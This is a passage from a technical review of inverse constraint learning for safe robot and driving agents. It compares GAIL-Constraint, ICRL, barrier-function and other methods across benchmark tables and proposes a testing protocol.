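Gaurav and colleagues tested GAIL-Constraint, ICRL and their own soft-constraint method on six tasks with known constraints. Two were 7-by-7 grid worlds, and two were versions of the pole-balancing task CartPole. In the "right" version, the cart must stay at x ≥ 0.2. In the "middle" version, the agent may not push right when x ≥ 1 or left when x ≤ −1. The last two tasks were Ant and HalfCheetah with a tighter limit of x ≥ −1. The table gives averages over five training runs, and lower values are better throughout.

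| Task | Error: GAIL-Constraint | Error: ICRL | Error: soft | Distance from expert: GAIL-Constraint | Distance: ICRL | Distance: soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 1.76 | 1.73 | 0.36 |
| Grid B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 1.29 | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| CartPole, right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 1.80 | 12.32 | 1.63 |
| CartPole, middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 7.23 | 13.21 | 3.04 |
| Ant | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 8.02 | 9.50 | 6.84 |
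| HalfCheetah | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 14.38 | 7.50 | 10.16 |

Good imitation doesn't guarantee a good constraint. The soft-constraint method had the lowest constraint error on every task. On Grid B, GAIL-Constraint imitated the expert about as well, but its constraint had six times the error. On HalfCheetah, ICRL matched the expert's visits most closely, but its constraint was the least accurate of the three.

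GAIL-Constraint imitated the constrained expert better than ICRL on four of the six tasks and did about as well on Grid A. It also trained faster in every environment, taking about two hours on Ant compared with nearly seven for ICRL.

GAIL-Constraint's constraints were less impressive. On Grid B and the middle version of CartPole, its error was the same as that of a network that outputs 0.5 everywhere. However, Gaurav and colleagues report that on three of the first four tasks it found the right constraint but spread it too widely over the surrounding states and actions, which the average error doesn't show. ICRL's result on Ant looks even worse. Its error was 0.41, while a network that forbids nothing would get about 0.40, because about 40% of the points used to score that constraint are forbidden.

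They also applied the three methods to recordings of real traffic on German highways, where nobody knows the true constraint. Their plots show the learned cost for each combination of a car's speed and its distance from the car in front. All three methods learned to require larger gaps at higher speeds. At 20 metres per second, each required 60 to 80 metres between the centres of the two cars, or three to four seconds of driving. Near 40 metres per second, the soft-constraint method required 125 to 150 metres and the other two 160 to 180.

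GAIL-Constraint and ICRL also assigned high costs to more of the situations that the human drivers had been in, and to some very large gaps. Penalizing very large gaps makes little sense for safety, and probably reflects how rarely the recorded drivers left them.

A second set of recordings showed lane changes with no other cars nearby. The soft-constraint method learned a sensible rule that forbids steering away from the target lane while the car is still far from it. ICRL did not learn a reasonable constraint, and GAIL-Constraint learned a blurred one that ruled out some of the drivers' own actions. GAIL-Constraint's failure is easy to detect without knowing the true rule, because if the drivers were obeying that rule, a learned constraint that forbids their actions is wrong.

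### The benchmark

In 2022, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark for constraint learning and tested GAIL-Constraint, ICRL, a binary classifier and their own variational method on it. Each cell below gives the share of episodes with a violation, followed by the feasible reward. Rewards are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Hidden rule | GAIL-Constraint | ICRL | Variational | Binary classifier |
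|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | x ≥ −3 | 0%, 3,480 | 40%, 3,020 | 0%, 3,810 | 47%, 870 |
| Ant | x ≥ −3 | 0%, 7,210 | 0%, 8,550 | 2%, 13,700 | 0%, 12,000 |
| Walker | x ≥ −3 | 0%, 28 | 19%, 127 | 7%, 93 | 0%, 49 |
| Swimmer | x ≤ 0.5 | 42%, 578 | 88%, 64 | 59%, 191 | 84%, 142 |
| Biased pendulum | x ≥ −0.015 | 100%, 0.85 | 73%, 1.02 | 39%, 6.64 | 58%, 5.73 |
| Highway, speed | at most 40 m/s | 14%, −19.3 | 31%, 0.97 | 24%, −0.90 | 33%, −0.29 |
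| Highway, gap | at least 20 m | 19%, −17.0 | 41%, 2.15 | 31%, 4.60 | 33%, 3.84 |

GAIL-Constraint had fewer violations than ICRL on five of the seven tasks, but ICRL earned more reward on five of the seven. On Ant and Walker, GAIL-Constraint never violated the constraint but earned far less reward than the best method, which is consistent with the criticism that it forbids too much. The Swimmer result doesn't fit that criticism, because GAIL-Constraint had both the lowest violation rate and three times the reward of the next best method.

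GAIL-Constraint failed in the opposite way on the pendulum. The cart earns 0.1 per step on the right and 1 per step once it is slightly left of centre, but the rule bars it from going much further left. The ideal agent balances in a strip only 0.005 units wide. GAIL-Constraint broke the rule in every episode, within about nine steps on average, since every step earns at least 0.1 and its feasible reward was 0.85.

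On the highway, GAIL-Constraint had the lowest violation rates and by far the worst rewards. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor rewards to its cars leaving the road much more often than the other methods' cars. A car that has left the road can no longer speed or tailgate, which may account for some of the low violation rate. On the speed task, its violation rate of 14% was not statistically significantly different from the variational method's 24%, but its reward was significantly lower.

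When Liu and colleagues imposed both highway rules at once, violation rates stayed about the same but rewards fell sharply. They also tried four small grid worlds, where they could map the learned constraint. Every method except GAIL-Constraint matched the expert's behaviour well, yet in most settings the learned constraint covered more squares than the true one. ICRL and the variational method both include a term meant to keep the constraint small, but Liu and colleagues conclude that it had limited effect. Over-strictness is thus a general problem in constraint learning, and it is severe in GAIL-Constraint.

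### Faulty demonstrations and noise

Real experts sometimes break their own rules. To simulate this, Liu and colleagues made their expert programs take random actions, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained a violation. As that share rose, the agents broke the rule more often and earned less reward. Performance fell most for GAIL-Constraint and the binary classifier. ICRL was the most robust, although its performance also dropped considerably at 80%.

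A classifier should be vulnerable to faulty demonstrations, because it learns to label as acceptable whatever the expert does more often than the agent. If the demonstrations include crossings of the lower bridge and the agent has stopped crossing it, the classifier's best output for that bridge is 1. Hugessen and colleagues later tested faulty demonstrations on HalfCheetah, and their results are consistent with the benchmark's.

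Noise in the robots' movements did less harm. Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise at every step, at three levels from 0.001 to 0.1. The methods generally kept working until the noise reached about 0.1. Moderate noise even reduced violations for ICRL and the binary classifier by making them learn stricter constraints.

Gaurav and colleagues saw something similar with their own method on Grid A. The error of the learned constraint was 0.08 without slipping, 0.02 when the agent slipped in a random direction on 10% of moves, and 0.08 again at 50%. They suggest that a little slipping takes the agent to more states, so the method learns to avoid more of them. Imitation still got worse, and the distance from the expert's visits rose from 0.36 without slipping to 1.29 at 50%.

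### New objects and new walls

In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, Jang, Song and Park (2023) ran a larger transfer test that included GAIL-Constraint. A simulated robot had to do one of three tasks: carry an object on a tray without tilting it more than 15 degrees, follow a wall at a set distance, or wipe a curved surface with enough force. Each method learned from 32 demonstrations. The researchers then changed the object, the wall or the surface. They counted a tray-carrying run as a success only if the tray and the object reached the goal with the object upright.

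The paper's own method, which learns the task reward and the constraint together, succeeded in up to 89.1% of the tray-carrying runs. ICRL and the soft-constraint method performed similarly when the start and goal resembled the demonstrations, but their success rates fell sharply with new objects. GAIL-Constraint and a variant based on AIRL had the lowest success rates throughout.

Jang and colleagues, citing Anwar and colleagues, blame an overly strict constraint, but their other two tasks don't support this explanation. In the wall-following and surface-wiping tasks, GAIL-Constraint often reached the goal but broke the rule at a high rate. A badly placed constraint can be too strict in one setting and too lax in another.

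They also checked whether the learned constraints had encoded part of the task. In 100 simple reaching environments, they measured the correlation between each method's constraint term and the true task reward. It was near zero for their own method and very high for the others. A constraint that correlates strongly with the task reward partly encodes where the agent should go, so it will mislead the agent when the goal moves. Their own method had an advantage in this test because they designed it for transfer and hand-picked the features that describe the task.

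### Newer comparisons

Hugessen and colleagues still used GAIL-Constraint as a baseline in 2024, but more recent studies have moved to others. *ILCL* (2025), which learns logical rules that extend over time, compares its method with ICRL, Jang and colleagues' method, and hierarchical versions of GAIL and AIRL. It tests in familiar and new environments, and counts an episode as a violation if any step breaks the rule.

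*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) uses plain GAIL, which has no task reward, but it is still informative because its demonstrations came from people. They steered a simulated point robot or car by keyboard through four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of safety tests, and recorded 40 demonstrations for each task. Each cell in the table below gives the average safety cost of an episode, then its reward. ICRL was run with two groups of settings, and the table shows whichever had the lower cost.

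| Task | No constraint | ICRL | Variational | Plain GAIL | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 49, 27.5 | 43, −0.5 | 63, 21.9 | 45, 7.2 | 0, 11.4 |
| Point robot, circle | 392, 58.8 | 34, 8.2 | 5, 26.3 | 34, 11.9 | 0, 24.3 |
| Car, press buttons | 299, 19.5 | 146, −15.8 | 35, −14.1 | 98, 0.1 | 0, 14.1 |
| Car, push object | 245, 1.5 | 179, 1.2 | 56, −9.1 | 88, 0.8 | 0, 7.5 |

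The people never incurred any cost, and none of the methods matched that on any task. The variational method came close on the circle task, where the only constraint is a boundary. On the goal task, it had a higher cost than an agent with no constraint, and so did ICRL under its other settings, with a cost of 63. This comparison is slightly unfair to both methods because they use a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the unconstrained agent in the table. Their own algorithm had a cost of 57 to 61 without a constraint, so the two methods made almost no difference to safety on this task.

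Plain GAIL was about as safe as ICRL on the two point-robot tasks and safer on the two car tasks. Anyone proposing a constraint-learning method should therefore show that it beats simple imitation, even when the task reward is known.

In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) object that constraint learning usually requires the agent to explore, and that it may break the rules while doing so. Their main baseline instead learns from a fixed dataset without further practice. Scores for a finished agent don't count violations during training. This omission is serious for GAIL-Constraint, because the discriminator learns what to forbid from the agent's own violations.

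### Why the rankings differ

ICRL performs as well as GAIL-Constraint in Anwar and colleagues' training tests but worse on most of Gaurav and colleagues' tasks. In the benchmark, neither method is better on both reward and constraint violations. Several differences between the studies could explain why their results differ.

Gaurav and colleagues set harder rules, such as a limit of x ≥ −1, which leaves a robot much less room to back up than x ≥ −3. They suggest that ICRL may struggle with rules more complex than the simple ones in its original tests. They also ran ICRL with its published settings almost unchanged on every task, and acknowledge that it may need tuning for each one. For their own method, they searched for a good budget on several tasks. Settings can matter a lot, as in the Safety-Gymnasium results, where ICRL's cost on the circle task was 178 with one group of settings and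 34 with the other.

Results are also hard to compare because a method can break the rule in many episodes but in few steps. In the benchmark, ICRL broke the rule in 40% of HalfCheetah episodes, which seems far worse than the expert-level performance that Anwar and colleagues reported. If each of those episodes had five violating steps out of 1,000, the rate per step across all episodes would be only 0.2%, which would be hard to see on a graph.

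Every study that tested GAIL-Constraint used it as a baseline for a new method, so the researchers had little reason to find its best settings. However, Gaurav and colleagues trained it for twice as many steps as Anwar and colleagues did on most tasks to make sure it performed as expected. Its poor scores probably understate somewhat how well it can perform. The finding that its constraints are too strict is more credible because separate studies reported it and the theory predicts it.

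Nearly all the tests with a known answer also use simple rules that the researchers chose. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists ten tasks with simulated robots, and in each the rule is a limit on one quantity. Five limit the robot's position, three limit a joint's angle or speed, and two limit how fast the robot moves. The tasks are harder than they look because the agent isn't told which quantity matters. Still, safety rules are seldom this simple. The survey gives the example of the safe distance between merging cars, which depends on their speed, the traffic and the weather.

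Even the highway rules are less realistic than they appear. Liu and colleagues considered a minimum gap of 60 metres, in line with the usual advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front. They rejected it because even an agent given the rule drove badly, often leaving the road to keep its distance. They also rejected speed limits of 30 and 35 metres per second, because many of the recorded cars were already going faster at the start. They settled on a gap of 20 metres and a speed limit of 40 metres per second, which their agents could follow. These limits are reasonable for comparing algorithms, but not for judging whether a learned constraint would keep a real car safe.

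### A test protocol

These studies suggest a sequence of tests for anyone who wants to rely on a learned constraint:

1. Plant a known rule and hide it from the learner. Check that an agent without the rule breaks it, and that an agent told the rule can still do the task.
2. Report violations per step and per episode, together with the feasible reward. Include plain GAIL and a robot that does nothing for comparison.
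3. Count safe behaviour that the constraint forbids separately from dangerous behaviour that it permits. Compare its error with the errors of a network that outputs 0.5 everywhere and of one that forbids nothing. Gaurav and colleagues also trained their network directly on the true constraint, which shows how low the error could go.
4. Check the constraint against demonstrations that the learner never saw. If it forbids many of them, it is too strict.
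5. Freeze the constraint and transfer it to a new reward, layout and robot. Try both a fixed penalty and a multiplier, so that a bad way of imposing the constraint doesn't count against the constraint itself.
6. Repeat the tests with rule-breaking demonstrations, with noise and, if possible, with demonstrations from people.
7. Give every method the same tuning effort, and count the violations during training as well as those of the finished agent.

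## Judging states the expert never visited

Suppose the expert in the bridge example also never enters the field behind the start, and takes a footpath on 5% of trips, but none of the 40 recorded trips include it. The probability of missing the footpath in this way is 0.95^40, or about 13%. The lower bridge is missing from the demonstrations because it is dangerous, the field because it is useless, and the footpath by chance. If the agent visits all three places, the optimal discriminator outputs 0 for each, because none of them appear in the demonstrations.

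*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) points out that an entropy bonus makes this worse. The bonus keeps the agent visiting every state it can reach, so the constraint that best separates the agent from the expert forbids everything the expert didn't do. The demonstrations give no reason to prefer one constraint over another if the two differ only in states the expert never visits.

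If we know the task reward, we can tell that the expert had a reason to cross the lower bridge. But the reward doesn't help us judge the field, where the expert had nothing to gain. For that we need another assumption or additional data.

### Barrier functions

Control engineers have a precise way to describe safe movement. A *control barrier function* h gives each state a score, which is at least 0 in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It must also leave the robot, in every state, at least one action that satisfies

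h(s′) − h(s) ≥ −α(h(s))

Here s′ is the next state and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The right-hand side limits how fast the score may fall. Suppose h is the distance to a wall in metres and α(h) = 0.2h. Five metres from the wall, the robot may move at most 1 metre closer in one step. At one metre the limit is 0.2 metres, and at the wall it is zero. If h is negative, the robot has to move back towards safety. A robot that starts in a safe state and always chooses an action that meets this condition stays safe.

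Distance works as a barrier function only for a robot that can stop instantly. A car travelling at 20 metres per second has no acceptable action one metre from a wall, so its h must depend on speed as well as position. Finding a valid h by hand is hard for complicated robots, so researchers try to learn it.

### A barrier function inside the discriminator

Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, build the discriminator out of a barrier function. Their method needs recordings of the expert's states but not of its actions. It works as follows:

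1. A network gives each state a score h(s).
2. For each move from s to s′, the program computes q = h(s′) − h(s) + α(h(s)), the margin by which the move satisfies the barrier condition.
3. The program uses q as the discriminator's score. Training raises q on the expert's moves and lowers it on the agent's. A separate term raises h on the expert's states and lowers it on the agent's.
4. The agent receives a reward computed from q.

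With α(h) = 0.2h, a step half a metre closer to the wall scores 0.5 from five metres away and −0.3 from one metre away. This discriminator has to compute every score from a single number per state, which may help it generalise, whereas an ordinary discriminator could give these two moves any scores.

The formula is a special case of AIRL's split reward, with γ = 1 and g = α(h). The other h terms mostly cancel along a trajectory, so an agent rewarded with q gets the most reward by spending its time in states with high h.

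The data for h crudely label every state the expert visits as safe and every state the agent visits as unsafe. The term that sets the sign of h therefore lowers it wherever the agent goes more often than the expert. If the agent takes the footpath on one trip in ten and the expert on one in twenty, h falls there, even though the expert uses the path too. When the agent imitates the expert perfectly, the upward and downward pushes on h cancel, and the data no longer determine it. The barrier condition restricts how an agent may approach danger but doesn't help locate it. Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that the method can suppress safe behaviour when the demonstrations cover only a few of the valid strategies.

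The sign term is also worth checking before implementing the method. As printed, it has no slope where h is below a small negative margin, so it can't correct the score of an expert state that the network has wrongly rated as very unsafe. The usual hinge loss does correct those scores.

Vishwakarma and colleagues first trained a simulated car to imitate one route in an empty arena. The barrier versions followed the expert's route, including a circling motion near the goal, more closely than the standard versions did. But for this test the researchers defined any state missing from the demonstrations as unsafe, so the test can't distinguish hazards from unfamiliar places.

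In a second test, agents trained in a maze whose horizontal walls moved during training, then had to get around a new vertical wall. Besides GAIL and AIRL, the researchers tested a planner that simulates hundreds of action sequences at each step and uses the learned score to choose among them. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Method | Collisions, standard | Reward, standard | Collisions, barrier | Reward, barrier |
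|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 20.5% | −0.03 | 0% | 0.30 |
| AIRL | 0% | 0.25 | 0% | 0.26 |
| Planner | 12.3% | 0.46 | 0% | 0.34 |

The barrier wasn't necessary for AIRL, which never collided with a wall without it. During training, standard AIRL violated the constraint less often and earned more reward than the barrier version. For the planner, the barrier eliminated collisions but reduced reward by a quarter. The comparison doesn't isolate the barrier's effect, because the barrier versions also use a different loss, and only the barrier planner has a replay buffer, which could have prevented some collisions by itself.

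The zero collisions with the new wall also have a simple explanation. The discriminator's inputs are the robot's position and whether a map shows an obstacle in the cell beneath it. The agent hits walls during training and the expert seldom does, so the network can learn that occupied cells are bad and apply this to a wall anywhere. This is useful, but it depends on having the obstacle map among the inputs and wouldn't extend to a hazard the map doesn't show, such as a lion.

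In the last test, Vishwakarma and colleagues trained agents in simulation and ran them on a real one-tenth-scale car in four obstacle layouts, with five trials each. The demonstrations came from a room without obstacles. Standard GAIL collided in 10 of its 20 trials and the standard planner in 6, and neither reached the goal. With the barrier, neither method collided, but GAIL reached the goal only once, compared with 13 times for the planner. Zero collisions in 20 trials is compatible with a true collision rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

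### Learning the constraint first

In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) train the barrier function without treating everything the agent does as unsafe. They assume that the designer knows the robot's dynamics and has a *reference controller*, a program that does the task without regard for safety. They also assume that the expert follows this controller except where that would be dangerous, so a place where the controller would have gone and the expert did not is probably dangerous.

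The program alternates between training a constraint network to tell the expert's states from its own and using that network to rule out actions. Once the network has converged, the program runs the reference controller from many starting points and labels each state it reaches as safe or unsafe, depending on whether the network's output is below a threshold. It then trains a neural barrier function on those labels. The barrier function serves as a *safety filter* that replaces the reference controller's action with the closest action that satisfies the barrier condition.

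The table compares this with a barrier function trained on the true labels.

| System | Collisions, learned labels | Success, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0% | 80.6% | 0% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 97.6% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 77.2% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

Learned labels worked nearly as well as true ones on the three simpler systems, but the quadrotor crashed eleven times as often with learned labels. Some of those crashes came from a shortcut that chooses actions from a coarse grid during training; without it, the collision rate was 9.3%. An earlier method, which has no reference controller and treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe, had collision rates of 69% on the car and 75% on the quadrotor, so the reference controller seems to supply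 much of the missing information.

The point robot's demonstrations clustered around the obstacle, and the learned constraint marked the outer parts of the arena as unsafe along with the obstacle. The results depend strongly on the threshold, which Yang and Sibai set between 0.3 and 0.6 for different systems. They suggest searching for the best value on validation data. A designer who does this by counting collisions has to know what counts as a collision, which may be impossible when the hazard is unknown.

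### Caution away from the demonstrations

Another option is to leave the ambiguity unresolved and make the agent wary of anything unfamiliar. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, the source of the Safety-Gymnasium comparison in the previous section, does this with a method called SafeQIL. Its discriminator φ(s) estimates the probability that a state belongs to the demonstrated ones. The agent's reward at each step is a weighted average of the task reward r and a penalty:

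φ(s) r + (1 − φ(s)) ln φ(s)

The next table compares this with GAIL-Constraint's formula for a small and a large task reward, using the same discriminator output in both.

| φ | SafeQIL, r = 1 | r + ln φ, r = 1 | SafeQIL, r = 100 | r + ln φ, r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 90.0 | 99.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 49.7 | 99.3 |
| 0.1 | −1.97 | −1.30 | 7.9 | 97.7 |
| 0.01 | −4.55 | −3.61 | −3.6 | 95.4 |

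The two formulas behave alike when the task reward is small. When it is large, GAIL-Constraint's penalty has little effect, whereas SafeQIL shrinks the task reward itself in unfamiliar states. SafeQIL is therefore much less sensitive to the scale of the reward.

The agent's estimate of the reward that follows an action, its *Q-value*, can be far too high in states with little data. For each unfamiliar state, SafeQIL therefore also finds the most similar demonstrated state and penalises any Q-value above the estimate there. (The published formula selects the state with the lowest cosine similarity, which is the least similar one, so this is presumably a mistake.) Because Q-values include rewards from later steps, actions that lead back to familiar states look better than those that lead further away, and the agent can learn to recover.

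On the four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, SafeQIL's average safety costs were 34, 29, 70 and 57, 14% to 35% lower than plain GAIL's. It earned less reward than GAIL on three tasks, and its reward was negative on the two car tasks. Each task had three training runs, and the standard deviation on the button task was 73, so the evidence for a safety advantage is only suggestive.

On the goal task, the penalty mattered more than the limit on Q-values. Removing the penalty raised the cost from 34 to 45. Without the limit, the cost was 29 but varied more between runs.

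Going from 40 demonstrations to as many as 320 made nearly every method worse on the two tasks where the researchers tried it. More demonstrations should have helped if chance gaps in the recordings were the main problem. The researchers suggest that the person's habits drifted over several days of recording, so that similar states were paired with conflicting actions. More recordings cover more of the safe states, but they can also make the expert harder to imitate.

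*Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) trains an agent to maximise the task reward while keeping its cloning loss, −ln π(a|s), low on the demonstrations. A Lagrange multiplier sets how strictly the loss is kept low, and the method uses neither a cost nor a discriminator. Papadopoulos and Vouros tested it on a marble maze, where the player tilts a board to roll a ball into a hole without crossing a forbidden line or circle. After 40 demonstrated games, the agent averaged 0.09 violations per game, compared with 1.54 for ICRL and 1.99 for an agent that ignored the rules. When the demonstrations passed the circle on either side, it averaged 0.025. With nine forbidden lines and circles, the average rose to 1.71.

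These results provide little evidence about unvisited states, because the test games started from the same positions as the demonstrations. The method restricts the agent only in demonstrated states. Elsewhere, the agent's behaviour depends on the task reward and on how the network generalises. The method also doesn't produce a reusable constraint, although someone who only wants a safe agent for the original task may not need one.

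### Several tasks with one constraint

A new task gives the expert a reason to visit new places. If the expert has to fetch wood from the field behind the start and walks across the field to get it, we learn that the field is safe. If the expert avoids the lower bridge in several tasks where crossing it would earn more reward, the most likely explanation is that the bridge is dangerous.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) judges unvisited states by elimination. The program samples trajectories that the robot could physically follow and that would have served the expert better. Each must break the unknown rule somewhere, or the expert would have taken it. If one of them crosses squares A, B and C, and demonstrations of other tasks pass through A and C, then B must be forbidden. With only the first task, any of the three squares could be forbidden.

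Kim and colleagues note that such trajectories are difficult to sample when a robot has many state variables. Their method uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the tempting behaviour. Like the procedure of Gaurav and colleagues, it alternates between training policies under the current constraint and changing the constraint so that those policies violate it as much as possible. Unlike that procedure, it trains one policy for each task and considers only constraints that the experts in all the tasks satisfy. It therefore rules out a constraint that forbids entering the field, because the expert who fetches wood would violate it.

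Kim and colleagues prove that, for a single task, at least one of the constraints found over the rounds yields a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert. With enough rounds, that policy's violations of the true constraint exceed the expert's by no more than a chosen margin, however small. The theorem assumes that the true constraint is among the candidates, but the program doesn't have to identify it.

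Identifying the constraint takes far more data. The sufficient condition from Kim and colleagues, which they call strong, requires as many different expert policies as there are state-action pairs. No policy may be a mixture of the others, and the constraint must keep each one from earning a higher reward. A 7-by-7 grid with four actions has 196 state-action pairs, so meeting the condition would take 196 experts. A few extra tasks will rule out many wrong constraints but usually leave several possible ones.

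The same rule must also apply to every task. A kitchen robot should keep away from a hot stove while it clears the table, but not while it cooks. If the program learns one constraint for both jobs, and the state doesn't record which job the robot is doing, it will learn from the cooking demonstrations that going near the stove is safe in both.

### Labelled bad examples

A recording of something going wrong is better evidence that a state is dangerous than the expert's absence from it. Such recordings often already exist, such as footage of drivers running red lights. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) trains an agent on a few trajectories labelled as bad and a large unlabelled set that ranges from safe to unsafe. The trajectories in both sets do the task well. The agent never acts in the environment during training, so it causes no violations while it learns.

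A network assigns each state-action pair a cost between 0 and 1 and adds up the discounted costs over a short stretch of a trajectory. If C is the total for a stretch, the model's probability that a bad stretch is costlier than an unlabelled one is

e^C(bad) / (e^C(bad) + e^C(unlabelled))

Totals of 3 and 1 give a probability of 0.88. Training raises this probability over many pairs of stretches, so behaviour that is more common in the bad set gets high costs. Some unlabelled stretches are just as bad, but the comparison only has to be right on average. The agent then clones the behaviour in the unlabelled set, with an added penalty for actions that lead to high predicted costs.

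Across six simulated tasks, Burnwal and colleagues' method was on average about 2.8 times as safe as the best method it was compared with, and came close to a method that had the true costs and rewards. On one navigation task, performance gradually declined as they reduced the number of bad trajectories from 50 to 5.

Labels give the network information only about the behavior they cover. If neither labeled set contains a crossing of the lower bridge, the network's cost for that crossing is still a guess. Each label also applies to a whole trajectory and doesn't identify the mistake in it, so if all the recorded red-light runners drove at night, the network may learn to assign a high cost to driving at night.

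### What the learned boundary marks

Even with ideal demonstrations, a learned constraint could mark either of two sets of states. In control engineering, the *failure set* contains the states where failure has happened, such as a car having hit a tree. The *backward reachable tube* contains those states and also the ones from which failure is unavoidable, such as a car heading for the tree too fast to stop or turn. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that constraint learning recovers the tube.

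The argument has two steps. First, a policy that never hits a tree must also stay out of the tube, since entering it means hitting a tree later. An expert who tries to avoid trees therefore behaves exactly like one who tries to avoid the tube, and demonstrations can't be used to tell the two apart. The second step concerns the first round of training the discriminator to tell the agent from the expert. The agent has an entropy bonus and no constraint yet, so it visits every state, while the expert visits every state except those inside the tube. The optimal discriminator therefore outputs 0 inside the tube and more than 0 everywhere else.

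The second step assumes that the expert visits every safe state, but real demonstrations don't cover them all. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining demonstrations from many tasks. If the combined demonstrations still miss some safe states, the classifier forbids those states as well as the tube.

Qadri and colleagues tested the argument on a simulated car driving round a circular obstacle, with about 200 pairs of start and goal positions. One version of the car could turn and change speed about twice as sharply as the other. The learned constraints resembled the tubes that a standard solver computed, and the constraint for the less agile car was larger. They attribute the remaining errors to places the experts rarely visited. They add that most earlier work used agile robots, whose tubes are hardly larger than the failure set, so the difference between the tube and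 the failure set was easy to overlook.

The difference matters when someone transfers a constraint to another robot. Suppose two cars are heading for a wall at 20 metres per second. The first brakes at 5 metres per second squared and needs 40 metres to stop. The second brakes at 8 and needs 25. A constraint learned from the first car is safe for the second but too cautious, because it forbids being 30 metres from the wall at that speed, where the second car could still stop.

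Conversely, if the second car's constraint is applied to the first car, it permits a state 30 metres from the wall, where the first car can no longer stop. Retraining the first car to satisfy the constraint for the whole trip can solve this, because the car will learn to brake at 40 metres, since braking later would take it into forbidden states. A filter that checks only the car's current state would let it crash.

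Under Qadri and colleagues' own assumptions, moving a constraint from a moderately agile robot to a less agile one does not make the second robot too cautious, although they claim it does. They assume that the less agile robot's tube contains the other's, so if that robot stays out of its own tube, it also stays out of the smaller one. The transferred constraint therefore forbids nothing the robot could safely have done. Among robots that differ only in agility, a perfectly learned constraint reduces performance only when the new robot is more agile than the old one. GAIL-Constraint failed in transfer for a different reason, which is that it forbade safe behaviour even in the original environment.

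Qadri and colleagues suggest learning the constraint from features that don't depend on how the robot moves. Another remedy is to learn a constraint from each of several robots and forbid only the states that all of the constraints forbid. Every tube contains the failure set, so their overlap fits it more closely than most of the tubes do. For the two cars at 20 metres per second, the overlap starts 25 metres from the wall, so it is no tighter than the tube of the car with better brakes. Using the overlap also removes a safeguard, because a state is permitted if even one learned constraint permits it by mistake.
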